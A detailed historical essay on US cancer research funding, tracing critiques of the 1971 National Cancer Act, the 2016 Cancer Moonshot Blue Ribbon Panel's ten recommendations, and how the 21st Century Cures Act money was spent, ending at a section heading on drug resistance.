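# The Cancer Moonshot of 2016, its 2022 relaunch, and the founding of ARPA-H

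## The 1971 National Cancer Act and what critics said went wrong

The Cancer Moonshot is the name of two United States government campaigns against cancer. President Obama announced the first in 2016, and President Biden relaunched it in 2022. That year Congress also created the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) on the model of DARPA, the defense research agency. At such an agency, program managers, who are technical experts on limited terms, design research programs, choose the teams and stop work that misses its targets. Much of what these initiatives tried to do differently responds to complaints about the National Cancer Act of 1971, which opened what became known as the "War on Cancer". The complaints are also relevant outside medicine, because a government that wants to fund AI alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers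 and users intend) has to choose among the same ways of handing out money.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main American funder of medical research. It is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, which in 1971 was called the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. NIH is a federation of institutes, most of them devoted to a disease or a part of the body. The largest is the National Cancer Institute (NCI), which Congress founded in 1937.

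### Grants, contracts and the two kinds of budget law

Most NIH money goes to scientists outside the government, most of whom receive it as grants. An investigator, usually at a university, thinks of a project and writes a proposal. A panel of outside scientists scores the proposal for merit, a process called peer review. An advisory council reviews the results, and the institute funds as many of the best-scored projects as its budget allows. Rettig (1977) pointed out in *Cancer Crusade*, his history of the Act, that under this system the scientific community decides what to support, and the direction of research follows the prevailing views in the field.

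NCI staff explained in a 1974 document, reprinted by the Cancer History Project, that a grant supports research the investigator chooses, while a contract buys research or material the government specifies. Kenneth Endicott, who ran NCI's chemotherapy program and later the whole institute, began using contracts for research in the mid-1950s. His staff, rather than an outside panel, then chose which lines of work to pursue. Many scientists disliked this, and they disliked the formal planning that came with it even more.

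Both directed and undirected research had produced successes. A medical committee that advised the government in 1945 saw wartime antimalarial drugs as the product of a coordinated attack on one disease, and penicillin as the product of research with no such target. The committee still firmly favored undirected research. "Discovery cannot be achieved by directive," its members wrote, and Rettig found that academic medicine still held that view thirty years later.

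Congress, for its part, handles money in two steps. An authorization is a law that creates a program or permits spending on it, often up to a stated ceiling. An appropriation is the separate law that provides the money, and it can come in well under the ceiling. For NCI it did so every year:

| Fiscal year | Authorized ($ millions) | Appropriated ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 420 | 379 |
| 1973 | 530 | 492 |
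| 1974 | 640 | 527 |
| 1975 | 804 | 692 |
| 1976 | 899 | 762 |
| 1977 | 1,074 | 815 |

The National Cancer Act authorized $1.59 billion over three years, the figure given in the Lasker Foundation's *The Promise of the Cancer Moonshot*, but Congress appropriated about $1.4 billion. People often confuse the two amounts. Even the smaller one was a large increase for the National Cancer Institute, which had received $233 million in fiscal 1971.

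### What the Act changed, and what its advocates promised

The Act owed more to Mary Lasker than to anyone in office. Lasker, a philanthropist who had lobbied for medical research since the 1940s, persuaded Senator Ralph Yarborough in 1969 that he needed an outside committee on cancer, and she had a large say in choosing its members. In December 1970 the committee recommended a budget of $800 million to $1 billion by fiscal 1976, a national plan, and a new National Cancer Authority entirely outside NIH. According to Time's *The Politics of Cancer*, former NIH director James Shannon objected that nobody could keep medical research in balance once a special authority had charge of one disease. The Nixon administration feared that it would soon face demands for an agency for every other disease.

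Congress compromised by keeping NCI inside NIH but giving it powers that set it apart from the other institutes. *The National Cancer Act of 1971* made the NCI director a presidential appointee and had the director send the institute's budget request straight to the president. The department and the head of NIH could comment on the request but not change it. A three-member President's Cancer Panel was to meet at least twelve times a year and report any delay directly to the White House. The Act also provided for fifteen new cancer centers and a "cancer control" program to spread methods of prevention and treatment that already worked. It let the director enter into "other transactions", which are agreements outside the standard forms of contract and grant, with terms the parties can negotiate more freely. ARPA-H now uses these agreements. The Act kept peer review, requiring the director to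 use panels made up mainly of non-federal scientists "to the maximum extent possible".

NCI's direct line to the president did not always protect its budget. For fiscal 1975 it asked for $750 million, the full amount in the pending bill to renew the Act. The White House budget office cut the request to $600 million, as the trade newsletter The Cancer Letter reported in *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants*. Congress restored most of the cut.

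The Act set no date for curing cancer, but its advocates had proposed one. In December 1969 the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer, a group that shared an address with Lasker's foundation, ran a full-page advertisement in the New York Times telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer. It quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy for childhood leukemia, as saying, "We are so close to a cure for cancer," and proposed the country's 200th birthday, in 1976, as the date. Yarborough asked his committee what it would take to cure the major forms of cancer by 1976, and in the summer of 1970 both houses of Congress unanimously adopted a resolution calling for the conquest of cancer by that year. Rettig noted that nobody in Congress, at NCI or among scientists spoke up to call the goal preposterous.

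Nixon invoked the atom bomb and the moon landing in January 1971, but by May, when he proposed his own bill, he was asking for patience. His *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* warned of a wait "of unknown and possibly anguishing duration".

### A promise ahead of the biology

Sol Spiegelman of Columbia University told Time magazine in 1971 that trying to cure cancer then might be like trying to reach the moon "without knowing Newton's laws of motion". The physicists who built the atomic bomb already understood fission, and Apollo's engineers already understood the mechanics of spaceflight, but cancer researchers had no comparable theory of what makes a cell malignant.

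The advocates' own advertisement somewhat supports him, since it said that drugs could cure four of about 200 types of cancer. In a National Cancer Institute document defending spending on basic research, the author admits that "we are, in truth, profoundly ignorant about the real nature of cancer".

Lasker's circle answered that people were dying in large numbers and that doctors can sometimes treat a disease well before anyone understands it. Farber had complained as early as 1952 that promising compounds went unused because there were too few teams and facilities to test them on patients. This is a good argument for more clinical trials, but it doesn't support a deadline, and Spiegelman's objection to setting one still holds.

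### Two opposite complaints about the money

For fifty years, critics have also said that the program spent its money badly, but they have disagreed about how. That disagreement matters more for ARPA-H than anything else in this history.

Some critics blame peer review for excessive caution. Gina Kolata made this case in the New York Times in June 2009, describing the grant system as "a sort of jobs program" that keeps laboratories going on small projects unlikely to take significant steps toward a cure (quoted in Science 2.0's *Cancer Research Grants and Topology Funding*). Her opening example, quoted in Econlib's *New York Times Article Shows Pitfalls of Central Planning* (2009), was Eileen Jaffe, a scientist with 25 years of federal grants who stumbled on results that contradicted the textbooks and hinted at a new class of drugs, then ran into trouble when she proposed to look for them.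 Raynard Kington, the acting director of NIH, came close to agreeing when he said the system "probably provides disincentives to funding really transformative research", a remark that appalled the B+ Foundation (2009), a cancer charity. Crosscut's *In cancer research, high risk is the new black* (2009) reports that Richard Klausner, a former NCI director, also thought the grant system was not working.

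Most of the evidence for this complaint is anecdotal. People write about rejected proposals that later turn out to be right, but not about the ones that would have failed. Science-Based Medicine's *Cancer research going for the bunt versus swinging for the fences* (2009) remarked that the press produces a version of the complaint every couple of years. Kington's admission deserves more weight because he was running the system at the time, though even he qualified it with "probably".

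The other critics wanted more peer review because they had seen what happened when managers chose which research to fund. NCI staff ran the Special Virus Cancer Program through contracts. The program searched for viruses that cause human cancer, in the hope of making vaccines. In 1973, after growing complaints from scientists, NCI's advisory board asked Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University to lead a review. His nine-member committee reported in March 1974, and The Cancer Letter printed the main findings. In fiscal 1972 the program had distributed $42 million through 131 contracts, while NCI's other grants in virology came to $7 million. The groups that reviewed the contracts consisted largely of contractors. Until June 1973, contractors often sat on the committee that judged their own work.

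Zinder and his colleagues objected to NCI keeping the money within a closed circle, not to the science or the size of the budget. They were "quite sure" that more would have come of it if NCI had distributed it by competition among many more laboratories. They wanted outsiders to hold the majority on every review group, all existing contracts to end within three years, and new contracts to be open to competition.

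NCI's staff contested much of this in a reply that the Cancer History Project reprints. They wrote that fourteen reviewers voted on each project by secret ballot, so no single manager had much power, and that the contracts had produced 1,183 publications in a year. They still conceded some points and promised a new review committee of 60 scientists, with a majority from outside NIH at each meeting. The reforms may have worked. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, examined another part of NCI in 1978 and found that ten of 57 advisers were leading contracts worth about $19.5 million in total. The auditors checked the files for four of the ten and saw no sign that an adviser's position had influenced an award.

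Fixing either complaint therefore tends to produce the other. Zinder's committee wanted panels of scientists to make decisions instead of managers, but the critics of 2009 were unhappy with what such panels do. ARPA-H, which gives decisions back to managers, may well escape the caution that bothered Kolata, but it then has to show how it avoids the closed circle that bothered Zinder. His committee conceded that much of the program's developmental work and screening "could never compete" before NIH's ordinary review panels, even though the field could not do without it.

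### Weak work that nobody had to stop

Zinder's committee also reported that the virus program's targets had grown vaguer since 1964 while its funding kept rising, until the program seemed to have become "an end in itself, its existence justifying its further existence". This criticism applies no matter who picks the projects. NCI renewed contracts almost automatically, and the committee blamed this in part for the poor quality of some of the research. NCI answered that each contract was reviewed every year and that reviewers could recommend termination. The committee's point, however, was that people who all held contracts had little reason to recommend ending one another's contracts.

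Kolata makes the same accusation against grants when she calls them a "jobs program." In her account, the money keeps a laboratory open and nobody asks whether its research is leading anywhere.

Rettig found that NCI's national plan served mainly to explain the program to Congress and the public, and had no significant part in running it from day to day. About 250 scientists had sat on forty panels over four months to produce the plan, which filled seven volumes. Outside scrutiny was also weak. The Act required annual reports from the director, the advisory board and the President's Cancer Panel, but Rettig thought them superficial, and he found the congressional hearings "cursory and uncritical". The Act did not require milestones of the kind a DARPA program manager would have had, meaning measurable results due by a set date, with continued funding at stake.

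### From the laboratory to the patient

The last of the four charges is that no one was responsible for carrying findings to patients. A congressional committee raised it while the Act was still a bill. The National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Act of 1971* quotes the committee as "very disturbed" to find that identifiable money for cancer control had run out with fiscal 1970. Lasker kept raising the issue, and by May 1974 she was pressing the institute to get results into practice sooner, according to The Cancer Letter's *Cooperative Groups Should Be Trimmed, Brought Under Control Of DCT* (1974).

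The Act did try to spread better cancer care. It revived the cancer control program, whose budget rose from $5 million in fiscal 1973 to $34 million a year later, and the new cancer centers were supposed to demonstrate the best current care to the hospitals around them. But the control program limited itself to demonstrations, field tests and spreading information, partly to avoid delivering care itself. GAO reported in 1976 that the centers had not become the places where local doctors saw the latest methods, and that NCI had never given them clear guidelines or a defined territory. Doctors also disagreed about which treatments were good enough to spread, a problem that reorganization could not solve.

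Rettig thought the gap existed because NIH was mainly a research organization. John Sherman, its former deputy director, described it as research and development with "a large R and a small d". Rettig thought NIH could either build a separate arm for application or stick to research, in which case the department would need another organization whose main mission was to turn results into medical practice. Senior people at NIH feared that a separate arm would eventually absorb basic research.

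### The case for the defense

Defenders of the Act mostly accept the criticism of the moon comparison and focus on what the money bought. Craig Thompson, president of Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital, calls the Act an investment that paid off over time. In the hospital's *Mission Possible*, he says that within ten years of Nixon signing the Act, Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop had discovered the first cancer-causing genes in our own cells, which nobody would have expected in 1971. Later drugs built on that work, including Herceptin, a breast cancer treatment that blocks the protein one such gene produces. *Cancer and scientific risk-taking* (Harris, 2009) recounts that Herceptin was also one of Kolata's examples, which somewhat weakens the case against peer review. The system may have been slow to back the drug, but the biology that made it conceivable came from publicly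 funded laboratories.

The age-adjusted cancer death rate (deaths per 100,000 people a year, corrected for the aging of the population) rose from 112 in 1930 to 130 in 1968, even as five-year survival improved from under one patient in five to about one in three, so the death statistics do not settle the argument.

The discoveries are a strong defense of the spending but a weaker one of the Act's design, because advocates of undirected research had said the country needed this kind of knowledge first, and a larger NIH budget without a campaign against cancer might have produced it too. The campaign also hurt research elsewhere at NIH. Between fiscal 1971 and 1976, NCI's share of NIH research money rose from about 20 to 35 percent, while the budget of the institute most closely tied to basic biology grew only from $160 million to $187 million, a cut after inflation. In 1974 the Nobel laureates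 Arthur Kornberg and Salvador Luria charged on national television that the cancer program was being funded at the expense of basic research. A week later Benno Schmidt, who chaired the President's Cancer Panel and was by then the most powerful figure in the program, came close to conceding the point. In a speech reported by The Cancer Letter, he told a meeting of biochemists that nobody could be sure cancer had taken the other institutes' money, but "it is difficult to prove the contrary".

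## How the 2016 Blue Ribbon Panel chose its ten research priorities

In January 2016, President Obama announced a "moonshot" against cancer in his last State of the Union address. Nixon had held up the moon landing as a model for curing the disease forty-five years earlier. According to Science News' *Panel outlines research priorities for ‘Cancer Moonshot’* (2016), Obama wanted to make the United States "the country that cures cancer once and for all". He put Vice President Joe Biden in charge. Biden's son Beau had died of brain cancer the year before, at 46.

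Biden described the aim more modestly. In a February statement, reprinted in the National Cancer Institute's *The Cancer Moonshot Blue Ribbon Panel Report at a Glance*, he said he wanted "to double the rate of progress" by making ten years' worth of advances in five. The White House proposed to spend $1 billion. The Cancer Letter's *Jacks, Jaffee, Singer Named Co-Chairs of NCI’s Moonshot Blue Ribbon Panel* (2016) reports that $195 million of this was for cancer research at NIH in fiscal 2016. Most of the rest depended on Congress.

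A White House task force and the Blue Ribbon Panel divided the planning. The task force, chaired by Biden with Greg Simon as executive director, handled policy across some 20 federal agencies and dealt with companies and charities. The panel handled the science and reported to the National Cancer Advisory Board, whose presidentially appointed members advise NCI.

### Twenty-eight members and 1,600 ideas

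NCI announced the panel on April 4, in NIH's *Blue Ribbon Panel Announced to Help Guide Vice President Biden’s National Cancer* (2016). At least 21 of its 28 members worked mainly at universities, hospitals or cancer centers. The others included executives from Pfizer and Amazon Web Services, the heads of two patient advocacy groups and the billionaire drug developer Patrick Soon-Shiong. Tyler Jacks of MIT, one of the three co-chairs, also chaired the advisory board that would vote on the panel's report. Another co-chair, Dinah Singer, was the acting deputy director of NCI, which would carry the report out. (The third was Elizabeth Jaffee of Johns Hopkins.)

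According to the draft of the National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Moonshot Blue Ribbon Panel Report 2016* (2016), the panel set up seven working groups, with about 150 members in total, that met weekly from April to June. Their subjects were clinical trials, data sharing, immunology, childhood cancer, prevention and early detection, the evolution of tumors, and implementation science, the study of how to get proven methods into everyday use. The panel also asked the public for suggestions through a website, by email and at sessions during the big cancer conferences. It received more than 1,600 ideas, which staff forwarded weekly to the leaders of the relevant group. But the website asked for ideas under the groups' own headings, so the panel had already chosen the subjects before the public could propose any.

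Each group had to nominate two or three opportunities "uniquely poised for acceleration". It answered the same questions about each opportunity: where the research stood, where it needed to be in one to five years, what it would take to get there, and what success would look like. The panel then gave priority to work that could reach patients soonest.

The groups made 13 recommendations, which the panel merged into ten. The tumor evolution group had proposed a separate study of metastasis, the spread of cancer to other organs. In its proposal, included in the National Cancer Institute's *Research Opportunities for the Vice President’s Cancer “Moonshot”*, the group attributed most cancer deaths to metastasis. The separate study is not among the final ten recommendations, but the draft report includes a part on metastasis in a set of tumor maps.

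The panel's account of its work doesn't mention any proposals it turned down. The panel also didn't rank the ten priorities or estimate their costs. This is a real weakness, because the list gave NCI no guidance about where to start if it couldn't fund the whole plan. Douglas Lowy, NCI's acting director, said in The Cancer Letter's *NCI’s Moonshot Advisory Panel Identifies Ten Opportunities in Cancer Research* that without new money the institute could start on only a small part of the plan, perhaps with pilot projects.

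The advisory board accepted the report on September 7, 2016, with one abstention, and Lowy adopted it the same day.

### The ten recommendations

Four of the ten asked for new science, four for shared tools, and two for wider use of methods that already worked. (This grouping is not the panel's own, and some of them could sit in more than one group.)

The most prominent scientific recommendation concerned immunotherapy, which turns the patient's immune system against the tumor. T cells, a type of white blood cell, can kill cancer cells that carry abnormal proteins. Drugs that help them do this had produced long remissions and some cures in melanoma, lung cancer and blood cancers. Yet only 10 to 20 percent of patients with those cancers had a lasting response, and most other cancers responded briefly or not at all. According to the National Cancer Institute draft, this was because researchers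 knew of few proteins that T cells could safely target, and because tumors create surroundings that disable T cells. The panel wanted a national network to find new targets and test new treatments, with a separate effort for children. If successful, this work would lead to treatments that worked for more patients and more kinds of cancer, and eventually to vaccines that prevent most cancers.

The panel also wanted to know why drugs stop working. A tumor often shrinks at first and then grows back, and several resistance mechanisms can operate at once, even inside a single cell. Recent studies had suggested that many of these mechanisms lead to the same few cell states. If so, a drug aimed at one of those states might defeat several kinds of resistance. To test this, researchers would compare tumor samples taken before treatment, after it and at relapse. The work would be a success if it produced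 tests that could detect a returning cancer early without surgery, and targets for new drugs.

A third project would examine stored tumor samples from thousands of patients who had received standard treatment and whose outcomes doctors already knew, hoping to learn which features of a tumor predict that standard treatment will help and which patients may need no treatment. Max Wicha of the University of Michigan, a member of the advisory board, doubted that old samples would yield much. He told the board that patients in clinical trials would allow better comparisons because they receive uniform treatment. The panel already expected the old samples only to suggest hypotheses, which new trials would have to confirm. The last of the four scientific recommendations dealt with childhood cancers.

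The first shared tool was a network that patients could join directly. Members would receive a detailed molecular profile of their tumor and could register in advance for clinical trials. Most patients get their treatment at community hospitals, but trials take place mainly at large academic centers, and only about 5 percent of cancer patients enroll in one. The panel would judge the network by whether enrollment became faster and the pool of patients more representative. A second tool, the "National Cancer Data Ecosystem", would link separate databases so that researchers, doctors and patients could add to and use them. The panel hoped it would lead to new insights and better care but set no figure for how much data it should hold or how many people should use it.

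Tumor atlases were the third tool. Most tumor studies measure a few variables at one moment. An atlas would map all the cells in a tumor in three dimensions and follow them from the first precancerous changes to metastasis. Eventually, a doctor could use it to look up whether a patient's tumor was likely to progress. The fourth recommendation in this group was for new laboratory and imaging technology, because cells in a dish and cancers in mice are poor predictors of how a drug will work in a person. One candidate was the organoid, a small ball of cells grown from a patient's tumor. Another was a device that a surgeon implants in the tumor, with tiny wells that each release a different drug, so that doctors can see which drug kills the cells around it. Researchers still had to show that results from both technologies matched what happened to patients.

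The two recommendations about existing methods covered symptoms and prevention. About 650,000 Americans a year were receiving chemotherapy, and nearly a third of patients reported three or more moderate to severe symptoms at once during treatment. Some gave up treatment because of their symptoms. Researchers already had reliable questionnaires for tracking symptoms, so the panel asked for studies of how to make them routine. It would judge success by whether such monitoring became standard care everywhere.

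Many people were not benefiting from what was already known about preventing cancer. Only 40 percent of girls and 22 percent of boys had received all three doses of the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which causes cervical and other cancers. About one in three adults aged 50 to 75 skipped regular screening for colorectal cancer, and 40 million adults smoked. Fewer than 5 percent of people with colorectal cancer were tested for Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of several cancers and that their relatives may also have. The panel proposed a national project to test everyone with colorectal cancer for the syndrome.

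### One proposal, from working group to report

The recommendation on childhood cancer shows how the groups' answers changed along the way. In many childhood cancers, two genes have broken and joined together, and the joined gene makes an abnormal protein, called a fusion oncoprotein, that drives the disease. These tumors often have few other mutations, so the fusion protein is an obvious drug target, but very few drugs at the time targeted one.

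The pediatric group's proposal, published by the National Cancer Institute as *Fusion Oncoproteins in Childhood Cancers*, named nine fusion proteins or families of them, including the one behind Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer. The group advised starting with 10 to 15 proteins. Researchers would build cell and mouse models of each cancer, work out how each protein disrupts the cell, find the parts of it that a drug might attack, and screen small molecules against them. A limited number of specialized centers would do the most demanding protein work. The group also listed six priorities for the next one to five years.

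All six are in the draft report, several almost word for word, but the panel moved them under the heading "What are the challenges?" and presented them as work that a network of investigators could do with Moonshot funding. The draft omits the 10 to 15 proteins, the specialized centers and the period of one to five years. The panel also changed the group's question "What would success look like?" to "What will it achieve?" but kept nearly the same answer: a better understanding of the proteins, compounds for use in research and, "potentially, drugs".

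The panel put all ten recommendations into this format, which suits a document for the public and Congress. Doing so removed most of what someone could have checked in 2021. Even the pediatric group's version had no DARPA-style milestones, but a program manager could have written some from it.

### Experts and the lines of work they knew

Gary Gilliland, who ran the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center in Seattle, told Science News that there was "not a lot new under the sun" in the areas the panel had chosen. He meant it mildly, since he thought Biden could help by speeding up the work. St. Baldrick's Foundation, a childhood cancer charity with an officer in the pediatric working group, unintentionally supported his point when it announced that it had already funded more than 370 grants addressing the panel's recommendations.

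Given the panel's membership, each of its groups was likely to conclude that its own subject deserved more money, and the procedure guaranteed each one a place on the list. AACR's *Expert Panel Releases Recommendations to Support Cancer Moonshot Initiative* counts 20 of the 28 panelists as members of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), including two past presidents. Scientists from Pfizer, Merck, Bristol-Myers Squibb and Genentech sat in the group that recommended a push on immunotherapy. The group that recommended a national data system had members from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and the Amazon member was a co-chair. The panel handed out no contracts, so it was not the closed circle that Norton Zinder's committee had found in the virus program of the 1970s.

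The panel's defenders said it meant to build on existing work. "We want it to be a pushy evolution, not a revolution," said Stan Gerson, a cancer center director in Cleveland who was not on the panel. Biden's target of results in five years also left little choice but to pick work already under way, because a new idea in 2016 had almost no chance of reaching patients by 2021. Simon defended the panel differently, telling the advisory board that it had pulled out "truly moonshot leaps" that had lacked attention or money. That description fits fusion proteins and perhaps the atlases, but not immunotherapy, which every large drug company was already pursuing.

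### What the panel left out

Mack Roach, a radiation oncologist at the University of California, San Francisco, was the only advisory board member to abstain. He wanted the gap in death rates between black and white Americans at the top of the list, with specific targets, because he thought the easiest lives to save were those of people "dying from reasons we already know about". The Cancer Letter counted eight mentions of health disparities in the 72-page document. Judy Garber of Harvard replied to Roach that disparities belonged in the document, but that NCI could not solve them alone and Congress would have to act. Simon said the task force would take them up.

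Electra Paskett of Ohio State University, another board member, also asked for more on disparities, and for figures on how many people each recommendation might help. The National Cancer Institute posted a revised report on October 17. The panel had added mentions of minority and underserved patients to most of the summaries and changed the immunotherapy trials network to a "translational science network" that would also collect and profile tumors. The new opening and conclusion included figures on how many Americans get cancer and die of it, but not the figures Paskett had requested. The report still had ten recommendations, and none was mainly about disparities.

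Steve Halasey, chief editor of CLP, a magazine for clinical laboratories, complained that the report had no specific goals for diagnostics even though much of the plan relied on laboratory tests. He was right about specific goals, since the panel never said how accurate a new test should be or when it should be ready. But the complaint is slightly unfair, because the panel did ask for blood tests that detect drug-resistant cancer and for wider testing for Lynch syndrome.

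Knowledge Ecology International's *Cancer Moonshot Blue Ribbon Panel Does Not Address Pricing, Alternative Funding Models* (2016) objected that none of the ten priorities dealt with drug prices. The panel answered that policy was outside its remit. It sent the task force a list of policy issues that included insurance coverage, patient privacy and barriers to data sharing, but not drug prices. Gilliland accepted this division of labor but worried about it, because he expected the policy issues to decide whether the whole program succeeded.

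One item on that list was "new federal research funding models". The panel spent five months deciding what researchers should study, but it left open who should choose the projects and who should stop the ones that fail. Critics of the 1971 program had disagreed over both questions, and the government returned to them in 2022 with ARPA-H.

### A decade of progress, with no baseline

The panel adopted Biden's target of doubling the rate of progress without saying how much progress an ordinary decade brings, or how anyone would recognize two decades' worth by 2026. The possible measures give different results. A laboratory discovery may take ten or fifteen years to affect the death rate, so a campaign could double the pace of discovery without changing mortality within five years. It could also lower deaths by getting people to stop smoking, without discovering anything.

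Only the prevention recommendation had a numerical forecast. In its draft, the panel predicted that more vaccination, more screening and less smoking would prevent nearly 400,000 cases and more than 300,000 deaths a year, with large effects within five to ten years. It gave no calculation for these figures, and the deaths prevented would be about half of all American cancer deaths. By the panel's own figures, lung cancer caused about 30 percent of cancer deaths, or some 180,000 a year, so many of the prevented deaths would have to be from other cancers. Former smokers also have a higher risk of lung cancer for many years after they quit. The forecast may be about right as a long-run maximum, but the timing looks far too optimistic.

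Gilliland told Science News that if researchers did not have "curative approaches to essentially all cancers" within ten years, "then we've failed". That deadline passed in September 2026 without such a result. Many in the field had never expected one, and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2016) reported that officials were still struggling to overcome such doubts when the report came out.

The first charge against the 1971 program was that its advocates had promised a cure by 1976 when nobody knew what makes a cell malignant. The 2016 panel mostly avoided that mistake. Biologists by then knew a good deal about the genes that drive cancer, and the panel acknowledged what they still didn't know, such as why most patients fail to respond to immunotherapy. Obama's talk of curing cancer "once and for all" was as rash as anything in the 1969 newspaper advertisement, but the panel did not base its plan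 on it. However, the target it did use was never defined, so nobody could tell whether the plan had missed it, whereas by 1977 anyone could see that the promise of a cure by 1976 had failed.

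## What the 21st Century Cures Act money paid for, 2017 to 2023

The Blue Ribbon Panel delivered its plan in September 2016 without a budget. Congress's *21st Century Cures Act* (2016), which became law on December 13, authorized $1.8 billion for cancer research over seven years, more than the $1 billion the White House had proposed. The Senate had passed it by 94 votes to 5, according to The Cancer Letter's *Senate Approves 21st Century Cures; CR Slates $300M for NCI and Moonshot* (2016). The bill's first item was named after Beau Biden, the vice president's late son.

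### A fixed schedule that still needed a yearly vote

The Act set up an NIH Innovation Account in the Treasury and fixed how much would go into it each year through fiscal 2026. The account paid for the Moonshot and three other projects, on brain research, stem cells and precision medicine (treatment fitted to the individual patient). Together the four could receive about $4.8 billion. Congress offset the cost with savings elsewhere and sales of oil from the national reserve.

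NIH could not spend an installment until that year's appropriations law released it. The American Institute of Physics explained that the bill's sponsors added this step to win over fiscal conservatives, who opposed any new "mandatory" funding, meaning money that agencies receive each year without a vote.

Congress had little reason to withhold the money. The account didn't count toward the ceilings on discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress votes on every year, so releasing $300 million for the Moonshot took nothing away from other programs. Withholding it wouldn't have helped them either, because the Cures Act barred NIH from spending the account on anything except the four projects. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cancer Moonshot* (2023) confirms that Congress released the full $1.8 billion. By contrast, appropriations under the 1971 Act had fallen short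 of the authorized amount every year.

The table compares the seven installments with the rest of the National Cancer Institute's budget, using figures from the institute's *Comparison of the Professional Judgment Budget, President's Budget, and Enacted Appropriations*.

| Fiscal year | Moonshot ($ millions) | Rest of NCI budget ($ millions) | Moonshot share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 300 | 5,389 | 5.3% |
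| 2018 | 300 | 5,665 | 5.0% |
| 2019 | 400 | 5,744 | 6.5% |
| 2020 | 195 | 6,245 | 3.0% |
| 2021 | 195 | 6,365 | 3.0% |
| 2022 | 194 | 6,719 | 2.8% |
| 2023 | 216 | 7,104 | 3.0% |
| Total | 1,800 | 43,231 | 4.0% |

The Moonshot money was a small addition to NCI's budget. The 2017 installment added less than 6 percent to the institute's regular budget, whereas Congress had raised its whole budget by more than 60 percent in fiscal 1972. The regular budget was growing anyway, and by 2023 it was $1.9 billion a year above its 2016 level. That increase gave NCI more money in one year than the Moonshot did in seven. Rising costs offset much of the growth. Douglas Lowy, who was again acting director in 2023, calculated that NCI could buy 13 percent less research that year than twenty years earlier (Lowy (2023), in *NCI's Fiscal Year 2024 Budget Challenges and Interim Paylines Explained*).

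The schedule was also uneven, with more than half the money arriving in the first three years and the annual installment falling by half in 2020. NCI grants often run for five years, so the institute could not count on funding staying at the early level. It paid for some projects up front and saved part of the money for later years, which it could do because the Act set no deadline for NIH to spend each installment.

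### From ten recommendations to funding calls

The Act described the research in loose terms, naming vaccines, diagnostic tests and immunotherapy, along with work of "inherently higher risk" that might transform the field. It did not specify how NCI should choose projects, and NCI mostly used its existing system. NCI staff turned each of the panel's ten recommendations into a series of funding calls, which are announcements inviting scientists to propose work on a named problem. The proposals then went through peer review.

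NCI director Kimryn Rathmell presented the full set of funding calls to an NIH advisory committee in December 2024 (Rathmell 2024, *Cancer Moonshot Update*). Most used ordinary NIH awards. Some were R01s, the standard grant for a single project, and others were cooperative agreements, in which NIH staff take an active part in the research. NCI also gave supplements to scientists who already held grants, and spent some of the money on its own laboratories and on contracts. In fiscal 2025, 95 percent of the leftover Moonshot money NCI spent went to research grants, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Moonshot*.

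In a funding call, managers pick the problem and outside scientists judge the proposals, which is a compromise between the two systems that critics of the 1971 program fought over. It partly addresses the complaint by Norton Zinder's committee about a closed circle of contractors. By Rathmell's count, 486 people had led a Moonshot project or part of one, and 30 percent of the lead scientists outside NIH were new investigators, meaning they had not won a major NIH grant before. She gave no figure for NCI as a whole, so it is hard to tell whether 30 percent is high.

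The opposite complaint, that peer review discourages risky research, went largely unaddressed. Congress asked for riskier research, but NCI sent the proposals to the same sort of panels that Gina Kolata had criticized in 2009. Some panels may have been bolder than usual because the calls were for bold work, but nobody seems to have checked.

NCI also changed some of the panel's ideas when carrying them out. The panel had wanted one national network that any cancer patient could join, but NCI built several smaller ones, including one for rare tumors in children and adults and another for rare tumors of the brain and spine. Its program for studying stored tumor samples uses samples from patients in completed clinical trials, which partly addresses Max Wicha's objection to old samples.

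### The immunotherapy networks

Immunotherapy was the panel's most prominent scientific recommendation, and NCI built separate networks for adults and children. The adult network, called the Immuno-Oncology Translational Network, had centers for engineering new immune treatments, projects on preventing cancer with vaccines and similar methods, and shared data centers. In a second round, NCI paid for research on the side effects of immunotherapy, which can cause the immune system to attack healthy organs. Related programs tested treatments in dogs with cancer and studied how the surroundings of pancreatic tumors protect them from attack. The pancreatic research led to several clinical trials, including one that combined a personalized vaccine with other drugs after surgery.

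NCI funded some of the prevention projects in two phases. A team first got money to show that its idea was workable, and it got the rest only if it met agreed milestones. This was the closest the Moonshot came to DARPA-style milestones. Rathmell did not report how many teams, if any, failed to reach the second phase.

She did point out that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved immunotherapies for particular cancers 124 times since 2017. She did not claim that the Moonshot had paid for them, and most of the credit probably belongs elsewhere. Companies were already working hard on immunotherapy in 2016, and a project that began in 2018 would rarely have produced an approved drug by 2024.

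The Pediatric Immunotherapy Discovery and Development Network concentrated on solid tumors, including brain cancers. Its projects included antibodies against neuroblastoma, a cancer of immature nerve cells, and personalized vaccines for children with the disease. Another team looked for immune targets on Ewing sarcoma. ONS Voice, a magazine for cancer nurses, reports an early finding that some children with a common form of leukemia may benefit from certain immunotherapy drugs.

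The most striking result in Rathmell's presentation came from a trial in a group of brain tumors that are almost always fatal. Children with one of them, a brainstem tumor, live for a median of 11 months, and only one in ten survives for more than two years. Researchers engineered patients' own T cells to recognize a molecule on the tumor, then gave the cells back. Tumors shrank, and several patients regained neurological function. The panel had hoped immunotherapy could do this for children. Rathmell did not say whether Moonshot money paid for the trial, so it cannot count as a result of the program.

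NCI ran a separate program on the fusion oncoproteins behind many childhood cancers. It has made progress on the first step proposed by the panel's pediatric group, which was to learn how each protein works. One team worked out how the fusion protein in synovial sarcoma, a soft-tissue cancer, finds its place in the cell. Another found that Ewing sarcoma cells can die from too much of the fusion protein that drives them, and that attacking a second protein, TRIM8, causes this overdose. This suggests a new way to treat the disease without having to block the fusion protein. The findings Rathmell highlighted were all from the laboratory, and none was a treatment.

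### Drug resistance

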